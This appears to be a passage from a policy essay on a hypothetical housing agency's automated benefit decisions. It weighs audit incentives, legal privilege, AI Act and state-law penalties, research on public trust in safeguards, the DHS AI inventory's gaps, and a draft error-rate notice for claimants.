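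An outside auditor has less reason than the project team to excuse a bad result, although an auditor that depends on its clients for fees has some. What the auditor checks matters just as much. An auditor who checked the housing agency's file only against legal requirements would pass it, while one who decided 400 refusals afresh would find about 40 errors.

### Candid records as evidence

An honest record can also be used against the organisation that wrote it. Suppose an analyst at the housing agency writes in March that the payslip fault probably affects 400 households a year. If the vendor repairs the fault in April, the memo is evidence that monitoring works, but if the system is still refusing the same people a year later, the memo is evidence that managers knew about the fault. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to write less down, or not to look for faults.

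Failing to check for faults also carries legal risk. South Wales Police lost in court partly because it had not investigated bias, and missing tests were central to the allegations against Rite Aid. California's employment rules also treat a lack of testing as relevant evidence. The agency's safest course is to record faults and fix them.

Legal privilege offers some protection because it keeps communications with a lawyer for legal advice confidential. The agency could have its lawyers commission an audit, but a court could still obtain the claim files, and another expert could calculate the same error rate from them. A consultant's report is also not always privileged just because lawyers commissioned it. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The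 same reasoning would apply to routine monitoring. The agency also cannot use a report to prove that it took care while keeping that report from the court.

Lawmakers could instead protect organisations that look for faults in good faith. US credit law already does this in a limited way. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results privileged, but only if it takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely violation. The protection covers methods such as sending in test applicants, but not analysis of existing loan files, so an equivalent rule for the housing agency would exclude its weekly audits, which rely on existing claims. Even so, making protection conditional on repair is better than the Texas wording, which could protect a company that finds a fault and does nothing about it.

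### Compliance costs and penalties

Official estimates of compliance costs in the EU have been low. The European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission originally put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000, then acknowledged that several compliance costs could be higher. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that human oversight would cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

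The housing agency's assumed costs are much higher.

| Control | Cost |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment (30 working days) | About €7,000 |
| Test of 400 refusals before launch | €24,000 |
| Weekly audit of 50 refusals | €156,000 a year |
| One full-time reviewer | €50,000 a year |

The Commission estimated that its proposed amendments to the Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Between €68 million and €204 million of the savings would come from changing the timetable for the high-risk rules. These figures exclude any harm the rules might have prevented in the meantime. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the changes technical.

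The maximum penalties are far larger than these costs. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, breaching a deployer's duties under Article 26, including monitoring, can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 27 is not among the provisions listed for this fine, so the penalty for a missing fundamental rights assessment depends on national law. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for a missing data protection assessment is €10 million or 2% of turnover. Both laws let each country decide to what extent public bodies can be fined.

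Actual fines have been smaller than the legal maximums. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor, just under €20,000, for using facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils, partly because the board's impact assessment was inadequate. In 2022 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. This included €450,000 because the administration waited too long to ask its data protection officer for advice on the impact assessment.

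In Colorado the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. In Texas it is $200,000 for a violation that the offender cannot correct, and more if the violation continues. Both states generally give organisations 60 days to correct a violation first, though Colorado can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law's first financial year, assuming it would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

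If the housing agency considered only a possible €450,000 fine, its €7,000 assessment would be worth doing if the yearly chance of being fined without one were above about 1.6%. The weekly audit would be worth doing only if it cut the yearly chance of a fine by about 35 percentage points or more. Since Article 26 does not specify a sample size, the agency could probably also comply with a much cheaper check. Fines therefore give it a stronger reason to complete the assessment form than to look for errors. If experts checked the sampled refusals before the letters went out, the audit would save households €520,000 a year, but none of that money would appear in the agency's accounts.

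## Publication and public trust

Gaining public trust might be another reason for the agency to check its refusals. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls federal agencies' public lists of their AI systems "a crucial tool in fostering public trust". To earn trust this way, the housing agency has to do the assessment and monitoring, and claimants have to hear about this work, believe what they hear and think better of the agency as a result. Suppose 20% of claimants read a notice about the agency's checks, half of them believe it, and half of those think better of the agency. Even excellent monitoring would then raise trust among only 5% of claimants.

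### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. A claimant who trusts an agency has something to lose and expects the agency to treat her well. The agency is trustworthy if it deserves her trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a review of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all.

People may support a technology that they do not trust, so *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* measured support and trust separately in a survey of 1,008 Americans. For example, a claimant might welcome automation because it pays most people sooner, but still keep a copy of every payslip in case it goes wrong.

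Trust in a faulty system harms people who would otherwise have challenged its decisions. If a reassuring notice persuaded 100 of the 300 housing claimants who would have won an appeal not to pursue one, those 100 would lose €200,000 in total. Scharowski, who studies trust in AI, therefore wants both trust and distrust to match what a system warrants.

### Experiments on safeguards

The best evidence comes from conjoint experiments, in which researchers ask people to choose between or rate imaginary systems whose features vary at random. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) gave 2,143 UK residents five choices between systems for processing work visas and five between systems for parking permits. The systems differed in accuracy (80%, 90% or 99% of decisions correct), cost, how much of the decision an official made and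 whether applicants could appeal, among other features.

People preferred systems that were accurate and cheap, allowed appeals and came with information about how the algorithm worked. They usually preferred more human involvement too, but accuracy and cost mattered much more to them. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people wanted them to make only about a quarter of the decision. Human involvement also did little to make up for poor accuracy, so the housing agency should not expect people to accept a high error rate because an officer signs the decisions.

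In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 US adults to each judge five proposals for government algorithms. People found an algorithm more acceptable if the agency notified those affected, explained its decisions, offered a hearing and kept a person involved. The researchers had also expected consultation with stakeholders to help, but they don't single it out as important. In two German experiments on policing and health care, with more than 3,000 participants in total, people were willing to give up transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness.

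These experiments support giving reasons, hearing appeals and making fewer mistakes, but they provide much less evidence about assessment and monitoring. Horvath and colleagues did not vary whether the agency had assessed or monitored the system, commissioned an independent audit or promised compensation. No published study appears to isolate the effect of an impact assessment or of monitoring on public trust, and nobody seems to have tested an indemnity. An indemnity would probably have little effect, since households never see the contract. A public promise to pay arrears within ten days might increase trust more.

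The experiments also test only whether people change their minds once they believe a claim. The UK researchers told participants that 99% of decisions were correct, but a claimant who reads the same figure on an agency's website has to decide whether to believe it.

### Certificates and seals

Organisations often use outside certificates to make their claims about AI systems more believable, with mixed results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification the most, even though seals for verification were the ones they understood least. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) was more positive, concluding from 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people that labels can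 communicate trustworthiness and ease worries about privacy.

One explanation for the conflict is a "tipping point", which *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes in its review of earlier research. Labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If that is right, labels raise trust most in mediocre systems, so it matters who awards them. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted "something centralized" so that companies could not invent their own labels.

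A seal of approval from a body that claimants had never heard of would probably do little to increase their trust in the housing agency. A statement from a local tenants' charity that had checked 50 refusals itself might persuade more people, but neither claim has been tested.

### What people say they want

In surveys, people express strong support for safeguards. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Most said they would be more willing to trust AI if organisations took steps such as monitoring its reliability. In a UK survey published the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of about 3,500 people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical trials, found that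 trust was lowest when AI worked without human involvement and highest when people worked without AI.

These answers show what people approve of when asked. Almost anyone will say yes to monitoring, because the question mentions no cost or results. The answers don't show whether a claimant would notice that the housing agency audits 50 refusals a week, or feel differently about a refusal letter because of it.

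Public opinion is also divided to begin with. Magistro analysed answers from 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries and found that 55.6% supported most of the proposed reasons for governments to use algorithms.

### What to publish

The agency can choose how much to reveal.

| What the agency publishes | What outsiders can learn | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a public register | The system exists, and what it is for | How often it is wrong |
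| Summary of the impact assessment | The main risks and planned safeguards | Whether the evidence supports the ratings |
| Full assessment | The reasoning, alternatives and predictions | Whether the predictions came true |
| Regular error rates, by group and software version | Whether performance is getting better or worse | What causes the errors |
| List of incidents | What went wrong and how the agency responded | Faults that nobody noticed |

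Error rates are the most useful addition, because they let outsiders check the predictions in the assessment. The agency should publish its officers' error rate beside the system's. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)* found that people tended to favour human decision-makers, but gave each measure of performance the same relative importance whether a person or an algorithm was deciding. Readers can therefore use the comparison.

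The agency must not publish claimants' documents, or figures for groups so small that a neighbour could identify a family. It can also withhold details that would help people forge payslips, and security weaknesses that the vendor has not yet fixed. The vendor may have a fair claim to keep its code secret, but the agency can publish the share of refusals that experts found wrong without revealing anything about the code. The agency should list what it has withheld and why, so that readers can challenge the reasons.

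### The Homeland Security inventory

The US Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory of AI uses is long but contains little information about performance. It lists 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). In February the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the inventory contained the required information.

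GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories and recommended that Homeland Security supply everything required. The department's next inventory still had gaps, but GAO's examples of missing information were basic, such as whether a system was in use yet. A separate review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examined the two cybersecurity uses in the department's inventory and found that one was not AI. An inventory can pass checks like these without reporting error rates for any system.

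The entry for Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app mentioned earlier, is an example. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the answer to a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results from that monitoring, so someone the app misidentified could not learn from it how often this happens. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose agents use the app, also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models behind it.

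Another ICE tool extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants. The department classified it as not high-impact, explaining that officers check the leads before acting on them. Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that this kind of defence rests on a fallacy.

A register also cannot show what the agency has left out. EconoTimes cites an earlier audit in which the department's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had excluded from public reporting without formal justification. Records that campaigners obtained in court show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare.

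In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security posted an updated AI inventory, three months after the deadline for its safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards but had also removed some. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the answers about the tool's safeguards. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to pilot status and deleted the same fields, which had all read "in-progress".

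Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the public inventory's entry for a translation tool because it named the vendor, the risks and the measures against them. But ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department has not met even the current administration's minimal standards. This seems to conflict with GAO's finding because GAO checked whether required information was present, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could judge the risks. The standards may also become easier to avoid. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a new policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive,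 including those on prohibited uses.

I doubt the inventory has made many people trust the department more, but it has been useful because reporters could compare two versions and ask why information about safeguards had disappeared.

### A notice for housing claimants

The housing agency could put a short notice on its website and send it with every refusal. The details below are assumptions.

> **How we decide housing benefit claims**
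>
> A computer system reads your payslips and lease, works out your income, and approves or refuses your claim. Last year it approved 90,000 claims and refused 10,000. Experts checked 400 of the refusals and found that 40 were wrong, or about 1 in 10. We have paid those 40 households what we owed them. The system wrongly refused about 1 in 10 claims from people with two employers because it misread their payslips. Officers now decide these claims while the supplier repairs the fault. If we refuse your claim, you can compare the income figure in our letter with your payslips. You can appeal free of charge, online, by phone or through an advice centre. An officer will decide your appeal, usually within eight weeks. If you tell us you might lose your home, we will look at your case first. Our website has the full impact assessment, the latest error rates and a list of serious faults.

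The notice uses "1 in 10" because people who are less comfortable with numbers understand frequencies better than percentages, according to research cited by Bogucka and colleagues. They also cite an experiment in which non-experts found a short description of an AI system clearer than a long one, but trusted the system slightly less after reading the short one. The agency should still choose the short version, because claimants need to know how to appeal more than they need reassurance.

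The agency has not yet measured its officers' error rate, so the notice omits it. Before publishing, the agency should also ask some claimants what they want to know. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends asking people what would make a particular agency trustworthy, instead of assuming or demanding their trust.

### When disclosure lowers trust

A manager might object that telling people about wrong refusals will make them trust the agency less, and there is some evidence for this. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants read about the benefits of AI in public administration, while others read about the benefits along with a risk, such as that people might not be able to contest its decisions fully. Trust in government fell sharply when participants read about the risks. However, these warnings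 were general, and a notice that admits a particular fault and explains how to get it corrected might have a different effect.

Lower trust may still be the right result if it leads more households to challenge wrong refusals. If the notice raised the share of wrongly refused households that appeal and win from 30% to 45%, another 150 households would get their money, a total of €300,000.

The objection is stronger if the notice also discourages people from applying. If 200 entitled households stayed away and each lost €2,000, the notice would cost claimants €400,000, more than the extra appeals recovered. The draft therefore mentions the 90,000 approvals and directs readers' doubts towards refusals. The agency should also check whether applications fall after it publishes the notice.

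The agency could test the notice's effect on appeals by sending it with a random half of its refusals for a year. Each half would include about 500 wrongly refused households. If 30% of those households won an appeal without the notice and 40% with it, the agency would see 150 successful appeals in one half and 200 in the other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It could also survey both groups about their trust in the agency. If the notice raised trust but reduced successful appeals, the agency should withdraw it.
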